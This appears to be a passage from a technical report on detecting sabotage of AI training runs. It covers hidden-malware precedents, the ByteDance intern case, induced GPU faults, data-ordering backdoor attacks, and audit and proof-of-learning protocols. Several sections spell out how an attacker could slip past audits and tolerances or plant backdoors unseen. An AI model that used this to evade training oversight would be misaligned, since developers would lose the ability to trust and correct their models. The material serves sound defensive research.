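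A simulated car crash on an infected machine would therefore come out right, and a test using a standard problem with a known answer would have cleared the machine. Fleet screening has a weaker form of the same problem. ByteDance's defective GPUs passed tests because the tests happened not to trigger their faults, whereas the people behind fast16 chose a trigger that almost nothing except the real work would set off. Sabotage code in a training framework could use a similar trigger, such as the number of GPUs in the job, and a check that runs a small model would never set it off.

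The code contains alterations for up to ten builds of the simulation software. Symantec suggests that the attackers added them over several years as their targets changed versions. The attackers appear to have added one set of alterations for an older version after a set for a newer one. The users may have seen odd results and gone back to the older version, which the attackers then altered too. This explanation depends on the order in which the attackers added the sets, which Symantec can only infer. If the explanation is right, comparing a program with its previous version, as OpGuard sometimes does, is a weak defense against an attacker who keeps watching the target.

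Accounts of the intended effect differ. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, an independent analysis from before Symantec's, suggests that the alterations may have made a material look stronger than it was, so that something built from the results would fail early. Symantec leaves open whether users saw a false success, a false failure or just strange numbers. Symantec's researchers were more definite in Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, where they say the aim was to convince engineers that successful simulated tests had failed.

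The physicist David Albright, who also spoke to Zero Day, thinks the engineers would have noticed bad results and wasted time trying to fix them. He doubts that the errors reached a real device. He believes the target was Iran's weapons program, mainly because of the timing, the focus on uranium and the access required, but he can't rule out North Korea or Syria.

The code is good evidence that a capable attacker built common-mode sabotage of numerical work more than 20 years ago. The evidence that it succeeded is much weaker, because no victim has reported a wrong result or a delayed project. Albright's reading is plausible: the engineers saw that something was wrong and looked for the cause in their own design or in the simulation software, where they would not have found it. That reading fits delay better than quiet degradation.

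fast16 also shows how little the number of known cases reveals about the number of attacks. It would not install itself on a machine that had any of 18 security products. The name appeared in a leak of American intelligence tools in 2017, and somebody uploaded a sample that year to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. When SentinelLABS published its analysis, only one of those programs flagged the main file, and with limited confidence. Sabotage that stays hidden leaves no record to count, so the shortage of known cases is poor evidence that sabotage is rare.

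Stuxnet, which attackers installed at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2007, replayed normal readings to the operators while it damaged centrifuges. In a training run, altered software could similarly report a normal loss for a model that was getting worse. Measuring a saved checkpoint's loss on a separate machine would expose this, and takes very little compute compared with training.

Stuxnet went undetected for three years, until it spread to systems outside Natanz and made them crash. Zero Day reports that Stuxnet continued to hurt the program after its discovery because Iranian engineers no longer trusted their equipment.

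### The intern case at ByteDance

The best-known case in AI training happened at ByteDance in 2024. On October 19, the company confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project. Chen reports in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* that the intern worked on an advertising technology team. According to ByteDance, the interference did not affect its commercial projects, its online services or its large language models. The company also reported the intern to a university and to industry associations.

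ByteDance made this statement two months after the dismissal, in response to rumors. TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024) traces the story to a report on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service. It also cites the news outlet Jiemian, which reported that training results had become unstable and an internal team could not explain why. Social media users claimed that the intern had disrupted more than 8,000 GPUs and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these claims "seriously exaggerated".

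In November, ByteDance sued the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern* (Xu, 2024) reports that a Beijing court accepted the case on November 25. ByteDance alleges that the intern tampered with code in June and July out of frustration over resource allocation. Mo and Goh (2024), writing for Reuters, cite a Chinese newspaper's account of an internal memo alleging "code manipulation and unauthorized modifications". The intern repeatedly denied involvement (TechNode, *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering*, 2024).

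ByteDance has confirmed that it found what it considers deliberate interference with a research project and dismissed someone for it. The method, the motive and the intern's responsibility are allegations. The size of the damage is also in dispute. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) repeats a social media figure of up to $10 million, about nine times the $1.1 million ByteDance later demanded. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, $1.1 million would pay for 550,000 GPU-hours, or 8,000 GPUs for just under three days. That is a significant loss for a research team, but small compared with a large training run.

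Engineers who see unstable results can't tell at first whether the cause is altered code or a defective chip, and may spend a long time testing machines before anyone suspects a colleague. According to ByteDance's dates, the dismissal came one to three months after the alleged tampering began. In the parts of its statement that the press quoted, the company did not explain how it found the cause.

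Some of the posts Rogelberg describes accuse the intern of attending meetings about the problem while pretending to know nothing. Nobody has confirmed this, but an insider in that position would learn which checks the engineers planned to run next. Many of the defenses in earlier sections depend on a secret, such as a random vector or the choice of steps to replay. These defenses would offer little protection if the engineers looking for the fault routinely shared those secrets with everyone on the project.

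The case is weak evidence about quiet degradation. If Jiemian's account is accurate, the tampering drew attention because the results were visibly unstable.

### Faults that attackers can induce in hardware

Software sabotage can leave traces in files, logs or memory. An attacker can instead cause errors in a healthy chip without changing the training software, and engineers who find the errors may conclude that the chip is defective. Security researchers have induced such errors mainly by disturbing memory and changing the processor's voltage.

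A Rowhammer attack reads some rows of a memory chip very rapidly, which can change the electric charges that store bits in neighboring rows until a bit flips. Researchers discovered this more than a decade ago in the memory of ordinary processors. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated it on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU that some cloud providers also rent out. The attack produced only eight bit flips, but some of them were enough to ruin the accuracy of image classifiers that had already been trained.

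Other researchers later used Rowhammer on GPUs to gain control of the whole system, according to *GPUThor* (2026). *GPUThor* reports that its own attack caused up to 23,500 times as many bit flips as earlier GPU attacks. It also cites an attack on ordinary processor memory that produced up to 550,000 flips per gigabyte, far more than the best earlier GPU attacks.

NVIDIA's main recommendation against these attacks is to turn on error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits alongside the data. These bits typically let the memory repair one wrong bit in a block and detect two. This works well when flips are rare, because two seldom fall in the same block. When there are many more flips, several can fall in the same block, and the memory may then fail to repair the data or even detect the error. *GPUThor* concludes that error correction is not a secure defense for GPUs.

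Voltage attacks instead make the processor calculate wrongly. A processor that receives too little voltage for its speed may not finish an operation in time, which produces a wrong result. In *Plundervolt* (2020), Murdock, Oswald and colleagues used a software control to lower the voltage of Intel processors, causing errors in multiplication and encryption. The errors occurred inside SGX, Intel's trusted execution environment, and let the researchers recover secret keys. Intel responded with updates that let owners disable the voltage control, but *VoltPillager* (2021) showed that a small device attached to the motherboard could achieve similar results.

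| Attack | Access needed | Effect shown | Main defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* | Running a program on the same GPU | Bit flips that ruin a finished model | Error-correcting memory |
| *GPUThor* | Running a program on the same GPU | Far more bit flips, which defeat error correction | Keeping untrusted programs off the GPU |
| *Plundervolt* | Administrator control of the host | Wrong results and stolen keys inside SGX | Disabling the voltage control |
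| *VoltPillager* | Physical access to the motherboard | Similar errors despite Intel's updates | Physical security |

None of these demonstrations attacked a training run. Most research on induced faults in AI concerns finished models, either while they answer questions (inference) or in their stored weights. A flipped bit in a finished model does the same damage to every answer until someone reloads the weights. In a training run, further training may undo the damage, so a saboteur would probably have to cause many flips or time them well.

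Comparing parameter checksums across replicas will reveal a bit flip that changes a weight in one replica, but it can miss a flip in sharded optimizer state, which may have no second copy to compare against.

Access is a larger obstacle. Developers of the largest models rarely let strangers run programs on the same GPUs, so the attacker would usually be an insider or someone who had already broken in. That person could instead alter the training code, which is easier to control than flipping bits. Inducing faults would mainly appeal to an attacker with limited access. Gaining control of the whole system would expand that access from disturbing one device to controlling a host.

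It is also uncertain whether the attack would work on the memory used in large training clusters. *GPUHammer* says its analysis applies equally to other GPUs, including those in servers, but its successful attack was on GDDR6 memory. Most accelerators in large clusters use high-bandwidth memory, which has a different design. A demonstration on one card also doesn't show how many other chips are vulnerable or how often anyone attempts the attack, so these results can't be compared with the recorded rates of accidental corruption.

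The voltage attacks are more relevant to the checks than to training itself. Chen and colleagues' test of an untrusted GPU relies on nobody being able to break into its trusted execution environment. *Plundervolt* shows that an attacker may not need to break in if they can cause the protected processor to make errors. On hardware with that weakness, the test could accept a wrong product even if its code and random vector stayed secret. An attacker would need good control over the errors to do this reliably, and *Plundervolt* does not include such an attack.

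### Correct arithmetic on data in a harmful order

*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to sabotage training without any wrong calculations. The attack changes the order in which a model receives its training data but leaves the data and the model's design unchanged.

Each batch gives only a rough estimate of the gradient for the whole dataset. Training normally shuffles the data so that the errors in these estimates largely cancel, but an attacker who controls the order can make many errors in a row point in the same direction.

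A model with one parameter w shows the effect. Suppose the dataset contains 50 examples that pull w towards −1 and 50 that pull it towards +1, so the best value is 0. Each step moves w a tenth of the way towards the current example. In a random order, w typically stays within about 0.23 of zero. If the attacker puts all the −1 examples first, w falls to −0.99 and then climbs to +0.99. The run has used every example once and calculated every gradient correctly, but w ends almost as far from 0 as it could.

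Real attacks are less obvious than sorting the data by label. Shumailov and colleagues assumed an attacker who could not see inside the model and trained a substitute model to estimate each example's effect. They tested image and text classifiers. A single pass through the data in a harmful order could be enough to slow learning or erase earlier progress. They could also plant a backdoor by choosing ordinary examples whose combined gradient resembled that of poisoned data.

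An attack that changes only the order of the training data would pass all the hardware checks. The chips work correctly, so replicas would agree and Freivalds' test would confirm every matrix product. Deterministic replay would also reproduce the result, because it is designed to feed the model the same batches in the same order. Even a replay on independent machines with separately written software would match if it took the data order from the attacker's records.

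Training-health monitoring has a better chance of catching the attack. Lost progress would show in the loss, and held-out tests might reveal a milder slowdown. The attack may also be harder to carry out on a large language model. Each batch contains far more data than a small classifier's batch, so its gradient is usually closer to the average over the whole training set and leaves less error to exploit. An attacker who can also choose which examples go into the same batch would restore some of that error, but the experiments were too small to show how much.

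A developer can check the order of the training data directly, with less computation than checking the arithmetic takes. If a fixed random seed determines the shuffle, a separate machine can generate the expected order and compare it with a record of the batches the model received. The record has to identify the data itself, for example by a cryptographic hash of each batch, because altered software could report the right batch number but load different data. An insider who can pick the seed could try many and keep the most harmful, so a developer should fix the dataset first and then draw the seed by a process that no single person controls.

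## Random audits by independent recomputation

Besides checking the data order, a machine outside the training cluster can repeat some of the training and compare the result with what the cluster recorded. Repeating the whole run would cost at least as much as the run itself, so researchers have designed protocols that check a sample. They designed most of these protocols for a different problem, in which a customer pays a provider to train a model and wants to know whether the provider did the work honestly.

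### Commit, challenge and recompute

In a typical protocol, the cluster saves a checkpoint every few steps and publishes a cryptographic hash of it, along with hashes of the code, settings, data order and random seeds. Someone then picks which segments of the run to check, using randomness generated after the cluster published the hashes. Separate machines load the checkpoint at the start of each chosen segment, repeat its steps and compare the result with the recorded end. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes an early design that combines the hashes in a tree and signs the single hash at its root, which changes if any part of the record changes.

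Without a commitment, an attacker who controls the cluster's records could wait until segments were drawn for audit and then replace them with correct ones. The commitment also has to cover everything that affects the result. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) tested commitments with parts missing. Leaving out the hash of the specification let a trainer swap the starting model unnoticed, and leaving out the hash of each batch let the trainer substitute other data. To restart a segment, the auditor needs the weights, the optimizer's running averages, the state of the random number generator, and the position in the data and in the learning-rate schedule.

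Each segment must also start with the weights the previous one ended with. Otherwise, an attacker could alter the weights between segments, and both segments would still replay correctly. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a related "gluing" attack, in which a trainer joins the start of one run to the end of another. Using the same hash for the end of one segment and the start of the next closes this gap.

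Even an insider must be unable to predict the draw. *ReplayAudit*'s design combines a hash of the record with a number from a public beacon, a service that publishes random values at regular times. *SciCheck* (2026) and *OVIG* (2026) can use the hash of a later block in a blockchain. An attacker who could prepare several versions of the record might still wait for the random value and submit whichever version escapes the draw. The auditor therefore has to accept one version, and settle which beacon value will count, before that value exists.

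Xia and colleagues commit to the record after the last step, which would be late for a run lasting months. *SciCheck* commits at the end of each epoch, a full pass through the data. Developers of large language models may train on most of their data only once, so they would need to commit at shorter intervals, perhaps daily, to catch sabotage before spending the whole budget.

### How many corrupted steps a sample catches

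Suppose a run has N auditable units, an attacker corrupts k of them, and the audit checks s at random. The chance that the audit misses every corrupted unit is

C(N − k, s) / C(N, s) ≈ (1 − s/N)ᵏ,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The approximation holds when k is a small share of N.

If an attacker corrupts 1,000 of a run's 1,000,000 units (0.1 percent), an audit of 5,000 units (0.5 percent) will include five corrupted ones on average. The chance of missing all 1,000 is about 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.7 percent. If the attacker needs to corrupt only ten units, the chance of missing them all is 95 percent.

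| Corrupted units | Average number audited | Chance of missing all, random audit | Chance of missing all, schedule known to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.7% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 61% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 95% | 100% |

An attacker who knows the audit schedule can choose targets from the 995,000 units that nobody will check. These figures assume that recomputing a corrupted unit always exposes it. Even then, auditors would have to recompute about 26 percent of the run to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of ten corrupted units.

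The damage that follows an error does not add to the number of corrupted units. If an attacker changes the weights at step 500, the cluster trains the altered model correctly from step 501 onward, and a replay that starts at step 501 will match. Xia and colleagues distinguish an error from the damage that follows it and show that a replay's result depends on where it starts. In a small test with checkpoints every five steps and a false update at step 7, their verifier also rejected the records for steps 8 and 10, because it had to replay from step 5 to check either one. An earlier version that did not replay the interval had accepted forged records for both steps.

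Auditing whole segments makes good use of each checkpoint but lets an attacker concentrate errors in a few segments. Suppose the million units are steps, and the audit draws from 10,000 segments of 100 steps each. An attacker who corrupts every step in ten segments has corrupted 1,000 steps, but a 0.5 percent audit misses all ten segments 95 percent of the time. Shorter segments reduce this problem but require more storage.

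An audit can catch altered software on every replica more easily than one bad host. If each replica commits to its gradient before the all-reduce, the audited unit can be one replica's share of one step. Corrupting the gradients of all 128 replicas in one step creates 128 corrupted units, and a 0.5 percent audit misses all of them only 53 percent of the time. An attacker who instead alters the optimizer's update after the gradients are averaged may corrupt just one unit.

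Detection can also come late. If auditors check 0.5 percent of units as the run proceeds, they miss about 200 corrupted units on average before they catch the first. If one unit in 1,000 is corrupted, the run will have processed about 200,000 units by then, a fifth of its million.

Random audits therefore deter sustained corruption much better than they deter a few decisive errors. Judging by the fault-injection experiments, ten errors in a million steps would have to be large or very well chosen to matter, and large ones would probably set off other alarms. The most worrying case is a single precise change to the weights that damages one ability and hardly moves the loss. Choi and colleagues say their own protocol can't detect small changes to the weights, which could plant a backdoor. A developer could audit the last steps before release every time, because no later training would repair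 damage done there, and choose the other steps to audit at random.

### Proof-of-learning and the attacks that broke it

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, wanted the owner of a model to be able to prove that they had trained it, for example after a theft. They also considered a developer who spreads training over machines that might fail or return wrong updates on purpose, which is closer to sabotage. In their scheme, the trainer records the weights every k steps, together with the batches, signatures of the data and the settings. A verifier starts from a recorded checkpoint, repeats k steps to obtain W′, and accepts the recorded result W if

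d(W, W′) < δ,

where d measures the distance between the two sets of weights and δ is a tolerance for differences between chips and software. To save time, the verifier checks only the largest updates in each epoch, on the theory that a forged record needs big jumps.

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much computation as training. Zhang and colleagues (2021) soon disputed this in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. Their forger places fake checkpoints along a line from a chosen starting point to the stolen weights, spaced much less than the verifier's tolerance, δ, apart. The forger then adjusts the training data until training on it barely moves the weights. When the verifier repeats a segment, the result stays close to the checkpoint where the segment began, and therefore close to the next fake checkpoint, so the forgery passes.

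Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack worked only when the verifier was lenient. Zhang and colleagues had allowed the model to differ by 10 percent after 100 steps, and the attack failed when Fang and colleagues allowed only 1 percent after 10 steps. They also found attacks that needed less computation and worked across settings. In one, the forger exploits the rule for choosing which updates to check by including some large, valid ones. The verifier checks those and misses the invalid ones. They concluded that nobody can prove such a scheme secure without a better understanding of optimization in deep learning. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed robustness to attackers as unsolved.

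If audits check only the largest updates, a saboteur can avoid every check by keeping corrupted updates smaller than the largest honest ones. A saboteur trying to escape detection would keep them small anyway.

*ReplayAudit* ranks steps by unusual changes in the loss and in the size of the update, then draws 80 percent of its checks from the top 15 percent of steps and the rest from all remaining steps. In 200-step fine-tuning runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, Xia and colleagues secretly quadrupled the learning rate at five steps. The ranking put three of the five in the top group, and 19 checks were enough for a 90 percent chance of checking at least one altered step, compared with 74 under uniform sampling. When they instead skipped five updates, the ranking put none of them in the top group in two of the three runs, and the mixed method needed 92 checks for the same chance.

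An adaptive attacker would aim for that second result. In the million-unit example, the same 80–20 split would leave only 1,000 checks for units outside the top group. If all 1,000 corrupted units looked ordinary, the chance of missing every one would rise from 0.7 percent to about 37 percent. A developer can still replay suspicious steps, as Google does, but should add those replays to a uniform random audit without reducing the number of random checks.

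### What fits inside a tolerance

Like the rounding tolerance in arithmetic checks, the tolerance δ in proof-of-learning lets an attacker make small changes undetected, and auditing more segments does not prevent this.

Small errors in the same direction can add up here too. If each of 1,000 segments moves the weights a distance of 1 and the auditor accepts a difference of 0.01, the errors could total almost 10 without failing any check.

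Fang and colleagues suggest a tighter rule that compares the difference between two updates with the size of the smaller one. The version they tested stopped all the attacks known at the time, but by simple geometry it could accept an update pointing almost 60 degrees away from the correct one. That limit may be strict enough to stop a forger who has to fake a whole training run, but it is very loose for detecting sabotage.

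The tolerance can also hide changes to the data. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes forged logs that replace some training examples with others while keeping the updates almost identical. In tests by Choi and colleagues on a 124-million-parameter model, retraining a segment exposed secret additions of 5 percent code or 50 percent ordinary web text. They warn that the method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments.

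Choi and colleagues also propose a test that needs less computation. A model does unusually well on text it has just trained on, and checking for this effect on 1 percent of the data exposes invented checkpoints while adding about 1.3 percent to the computation. The test is less useful against sabotage, because the victim's model really has trained on the data, and a small error in its gradients would probably not remove the effect.

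Their treatment of the data order is more useful. They derive both the starting weights and the order from a hash of the whole dataset, so changing one bit of data reshuffles everything. That makes it much harder to design data that pushes the model in a chosen direction at a chosen moment. But the trainer may also mix in a 32-bit number of their choice, so an insider could search about 4.3 billion orders for a harmful one unless that number also comes from a public beacon.

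*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a protocol in which protected hardware recomputes a sample of steps. The protocol handles large and small deviations separately. Sampling has a chance of catching large deviations if they are repeated, and separate ledgers limit the total of the small deviations that the tolerance allows.

### Making the comparison exact

With bit-for-bit replay, the auditor needs no tolerance for numerical differences, and the chance of detection depends only on how many units the attacker corrupts and how many the auditor checks.

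Exact replay is easiest on matching machines. Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 steps of fine-tuning on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using the same type of GPU and the same software, and the results matched bit for bit. When an accelerator lacks a deterministic version of an operation, AFTUNE, the system described in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), isolates the layers that use that operation and saves checkpoints for them at every step boundary.

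Two GPUs can return different results for the same tiny calculation. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the list (65504, 1, −65504, 1) by (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001), entry by entry, and adds the results. One NVIDIA GPU returns 0 and another returns 0.0020.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, remove most of the small differences between GPUs' results by calculating in 64-bit precision and rounding to 32 bits after each layer. A difference remains when two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary, as when 2.4999 rounds to 2 and 2.5001 rounds to 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded values close to a boundary, and the auditor copies that choice when its own value is also close. With this method, each of two small models ended with the same weights when trained on three different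 types of GPU.

The rounding log gives a little freedom to an attacker who knows which GPU the auditor uses. The attacker could choose the rounding direction wherever both machines' values are near a rounding boundary, so n such values allow 2ⁿ possible models. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per step, each affecting the last digits of one number. This is far less freedom than a tolerance on all the weights would give, and Srivastava and colleagues think it is too little to plant a chosen behavior, though they leave the question open.

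Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, instead fix the order of every addition on every kind of chip. They pre-trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 48 GPUs and published a hash for each step. Anyone can repeat a step on a single CPU, NVIDIA GPU or Apple GPU and check that the bits match. The auditor's machine does each GPU's work in turn, then adds the gradients in the same order as the cluster did. The data order depends only on the seed and the dataset, so it is the same for any number of machines. This training was about five times slower than with ordinary software.

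*Hawkeye* describes a way for an auditor to reproduce the cluster's fast calculations without changing how the cluster does them. Badash and colleagues fed carefully chosen numbers to NVIDIA's matrix-multiplication circuits to find out how the circuits order and round sums, then wrote a program that does the same on an ordinary processor. The program reproduced all 100,000 random test multiplications exactly. It is slow and covers only matrix multiplication, so it can't yet replay a whole training step.

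None of these demonstrations comes close in size to the largest runs, which also split single layers across devices and place different groups of layers on different devices. ByteDance and Google replay such runs exactly, but on their own hardware and software.

### Tracing a mismatch to one operation

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called refereed delegation. A customer gives the same training job to two or more providers and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee with little computing power finds out who is wrong.

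Suppose two providers disagree about the outcome of a million steps. Each sends the referee the hashes of 20 evenly spaced checkpoints, and the referee finds the first that differs. The providers repeat only the twentieth of the run that ends at that checkpoint, recording 20 checkpoints within it. After five rounds, they have narrowed the dispute to a single step, and each has repeated a little over 5 percent of its work. They then send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step. The referee finds the first operation whose hashes differ and, if both providers started it from the same inputs, recomputes only that operation.

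The referee reaches the right answer if even one provider is honest, whereas *OVIG* relies on a majority of a committee. But if every provider makes the same error, no dispute arises and the referee won't catch it. Arun and colleagues warn that providers might collude or suffer related faults, for example because they use the same data center.

A developer could use the same search after a failed audit, because a mismatch doesn't by itself show sabotage. At the rate Google reported for Gemini 2.5, a million steps would contain about 150 accidental errors. If no other check removed them, a 0.5 percent audit would include at least one about half the time. After finding the operation that differs, engineers can rerun it with the cluster's software on a healthy chip. If the wrong answer appears again, they should suspect the software. Otherwise, a faulty chip is more likely, although a compromised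 host could also have behaved correctly the second time.

Finding the first corrupted step is harder. The referee's search works because two complete runs differ from some point onward. A random audit has only one complete run, in which the steps after an error correctly continue training the damaged model. The developer would have to recompute every earlier segment to be sure which checkpoint is safe. Each segment starts from its own checkpoint, so many machines could recompute the segments in parallel.

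### When the trainer is the victim

Nearly all these protocols protect an honest verifier from a dishonest trainer. Xia and colleagues, for example, assume that the trainer may control the whole computation but does not collude with the auditor. But in a sabotage case, the developer wants the truth, and the attacker may control one host, the shared software or an employee's account.

A developer auditing its own training run can give the auditor the data, weights and code without revealing secrets to a customer, and can choose deterministic software from the start. Proof-of-learning's central difficulty, that someone might produce a convincing record without doing the training, mostly disappears because a saboteur has no need to save the victim's computation. The weaknesses that forgers exploited still matter, because a saboteur can also keep changes within the allowed tolerance or avoid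 predictable checks.

The detection probabilities are the same for sabotage as for hardware errors, because they depend on how many units are corrupted and on whether the draw is fair. Commitments are still necessary because an attacker on the cluster might rewrite its records, but the commitments should go to storage that the cluster's administrators can't alter.

Random audits deter saboteurs less well than they deter companies that sell training, which have payments and customers to lose. Xia and colleagues note that economic deterrence requires enforceable penalties, and a foreign intelligence service may not fear any penalty the developer could impose. If the service only wants to delay the run, a failed audit that sends the developer back to an old checkpoint may even help it.

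An audit also shows only that the run followed its declared program. Xia and colleagues leave harmful data that the trainer has openly committed to out of scope, and a run that used such data would pass the audit. A customer who outsources training knows what the specification asks for because they wrote it, but in a sabotage case an insider may have written part of it. The developer therefore needs people to review the code, data and settings before the cluster commits to them.

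### What audit machines can safely share with the cluster

When a developer audits its own training run, the weakest assumption is that the verifier is honest. A customer and a training company usually have different staff, networks and software, but a developer's audit machines may share all three with the training cluster. The table shows which kinds of corruption an exact recomputation would expose, assuming the attacker has not separately compromised the audit machines.

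| Where the audit runs | One bad chip or host | Program altered only in the cluster's memory | Altered software package | Altered source code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other machines in the cluster | Yes | Not if they are altered too | No | No |
| Separate machines, same software package | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Separate machines, software rebuilt from reviewed source | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the build tools are clean | Only if reviewers remove it |
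| Separate machines, separately written software | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless both programs contain it |

Exact comparison is simplest when both sides run the same code, but then they are also most likely to share an alteration. In *OPEN-1B*, for example, auditors can use a different maker's chips, which would expose a flaw specific to NVIDIA's, but they rely on the same proprietary library of operations as the cluster. An alteration to the part of that library common to all chips would give the auditors and the cluster the same wrong bits, so the comparison would miss it.

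The two sides could instead share a written specification of how to order and round each calculation, and write their programs separately. *Hawkeye* is a step in this direction, because its simulator follows the chip's observed behavior and contains none of the cluster's training code. OpGuard's comparisons between separate frameworks suggest the approach can work for complete models. Writing and maintaining a second program would take a lot of engineering, so a developer might begin with the software rebuilt from source and use the separate program for a smaller sample.

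Separate software helps little if the cluster can change what the auditor sees. The audit machines should take training data from the original store, regenerate the data order themselves, and check each starting checkpoint against the committed hash. They also need their own administrators and passwords, since fast16 spread through a network with weak passwords.

Audit results should go first to someone outside the training team, because an insider who hears about a mismatch can stop the corruption, and later audits of new steps will then find nothing. The insider can't undo steps already committed, so the developer can draw a larger sample from those if the checkpoints still exist. To save space, *SciCheck* deletes every segment that the first draw did not choose, which would make a larger sample impossible.

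## The compute cost of stronger redundancy

A 1 percent audit adds about 1 percent to the run's compute, because the audit machines repeat the sampled work once. Other kinds of redundancy add between slightly less than that and twice the run's compute. The table compares five options and shows which of the four levels of access (inducing faults on one device, controlling one host, controlling shared software, or knowing the checks as an insider) would let an attacker defeat each one.

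| Option | Extra computation | Memory, storage and network | What it detects | Access that defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic tests (eight hours every 45 days) | 0.7% | Very little, but machines leave service | Defects that the test triggers | Any of the four, if the attacker can pause the fault during tests |
| Built-in checksums and fingerprints (AEGIS) | 0.86% with sampling, up to 2.6% with fuller coverage | A few saved rows for each suspicious calculation | Errors in covered calculations that exceed a tolerance or differ between two passes | One host, shared software, or an insider who can fit errors inside the tolerance |
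| Random audit of 1% of the run | 1% | Stored checkpoints and separate machines | Any departure from the declared program in the sampled work | Shared software, if the auditors use it too, or an insider who can see the draw or alter the declared program |
| Full duplication | 100% | A second set of machines, or half the speed | Any error that the two copies don't share | Shared software, or an insider who can change it |
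| Triplication with voting | 200% | Two more sets of machines, or a third of the speed | The same errors, and which copy is wrong | Shared software, an insider who can change it, or control of hosts in two copies |

The most demanding option uses almost 300 times as much compute as the least demanding, but an attacker who controls the shared software can defeat both. Only an audit that runs on separately built software remains effective against that attacker.

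### What the cheap checks cost in practice

Lei and colleagues tested AEGIS on models with 70 billion and 268 billion parameters, using 128 to 1,024 GPUs. Row checksums alone slowed training by up to 2.1 percent. They do not fully cover the calculation of weight gradients, so AEGIS can add column checksums, which raised the maximum slowdown to 2.6 percent. Most of the difference comes from copying an extra column into memory in case AEGIS has to repeat the calculation.

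The slowdown rises roughly in proportion to the share of calculations that AEGIS checks. ByteDance sets a limit on the slowdown and adjusts the sampling to fit, so the 0.86 percent in production reflects the limit the company chose. Checking enough calculations to raise the slowdown to 2.6 percent would cover accidental errors more fully, but it would be less useful against an attacker who keeps errors within the tolerance.

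AEGIS needs little extra memory to recheck a forward multiplication, because the model weights usually stay on the GPU anyway.

SDCHunter, which compares two halves of the cluster after an alarm, added between 1.14 and 3.90 percent to running time in tests by Zheng and colleagues. The lowest figure came from a 150-billion-parameter model on 512 GPUs and the highest from a 50-billion-parameter model on 128. In the same tests, fingerprinting every intermediate array added between 71 and 591 percent, largely because the GPUs' memory was nearly full and the system had to move arrays to the host. Comparing two copies in full can therefore take longer than computing the second copy, and duplication is practical only with a few well-placed fingerprints.

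Exact comparison also needs deterministic training, which at ByteDance changed step time by less than 0.01 percent. That figure comes from one cluster, running software that ByteDance's engineers had already rewritten. *OPEN-1B*, which gives the same bits on several makes of chip, trained about five times more slowly than ordinary software. For a large run, that slowdown would use more compute than triplication. A developer who wants auditors to use different hardware would do better to let the cluster run at full speed and have the auditors imitate its arithmetic. If imitation made the auditors five times slower, auditing 1 percent of the run would add 5 percent to its compute, whereas slowing the whole cluster fivefold would add 400 percent.

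### Why a second copy costs as much as the first

If a developer pairs the 128 replicas in a cluster so that both members of each pair process the same batch, the cluster processes 64 batches per step instead of 128. Training on the same amount of data then takes twice as many GPU-hours. The developer can either rent a second cluster or accept a run that takes twice as long.

A third copy for majority voting raises the overhead to 200 percent, but has little benefit if the first two copies rarely disagree. SDCHunter runs a third calculation only when two copies disagree. At Google's rate of about one corrupted step in 6,700, the overhead of that approach would be about 100.015 percent. The main advantage of full triplication is that it avoids the pause while the third calculation runs.

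*DRACO* (2018) organizes this duplication by giving workers overlapping batches, so that the server can recover exactly the gradient it would have received without an attack. This guarantee is much stronger than that of a median or trimmed mean. To tolerate s corrupt workers, however, *DRACO* needs at least 2s + 1 workers to compute each gradient, so tolerating one corrupt worker triples the computation and tolerating ten multiplies it by 21.

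*DETOX* (2019), by largely the same researchers, keeps the number of copies small. It divides the workers into small groups, gives every member of a group the same data, and takes a majority vote in each group. A robust rule then combines the winning results. If 24 percent of workers are corrupt and are assigned to groups of three at random, about 14.5 percent of groups will have a corrupt majority, and if 10 percent are corrupt, only 2.8 percent will. The robust rule therefore has a smaller share of corrupt inputs to handle, but groups of three still triple the computation.

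These designs suit a server that must accept or reject each gradient immediately. A data center can store its inputs and rerun doubtful steps later, which makes permanent duplication hard to justify. Both designs also assume that most workers run honest software.

### Cryptographic proofs

In principle, a cluster could attach a short cryptographic proof to its results showing that it ran every step of the declared program. Nobody would need to repeat the training or trust the machines that did it.

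Producing such a proof takes far more computation than training does. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues reported about 15 minutes of proving time for one training step of an image classifier with 10 million parameters and a batch of 16 images. Checking the proof took 130 milliseconds, no matter how long the training had lasted. If an ordinary GPU needs ten milliseconds for the same step, the proof takes 90,000 times as long as the training. The comparison is rough because the hardware differs, but even if proving were a thousand times faster, it would still take 90 times as long as training.

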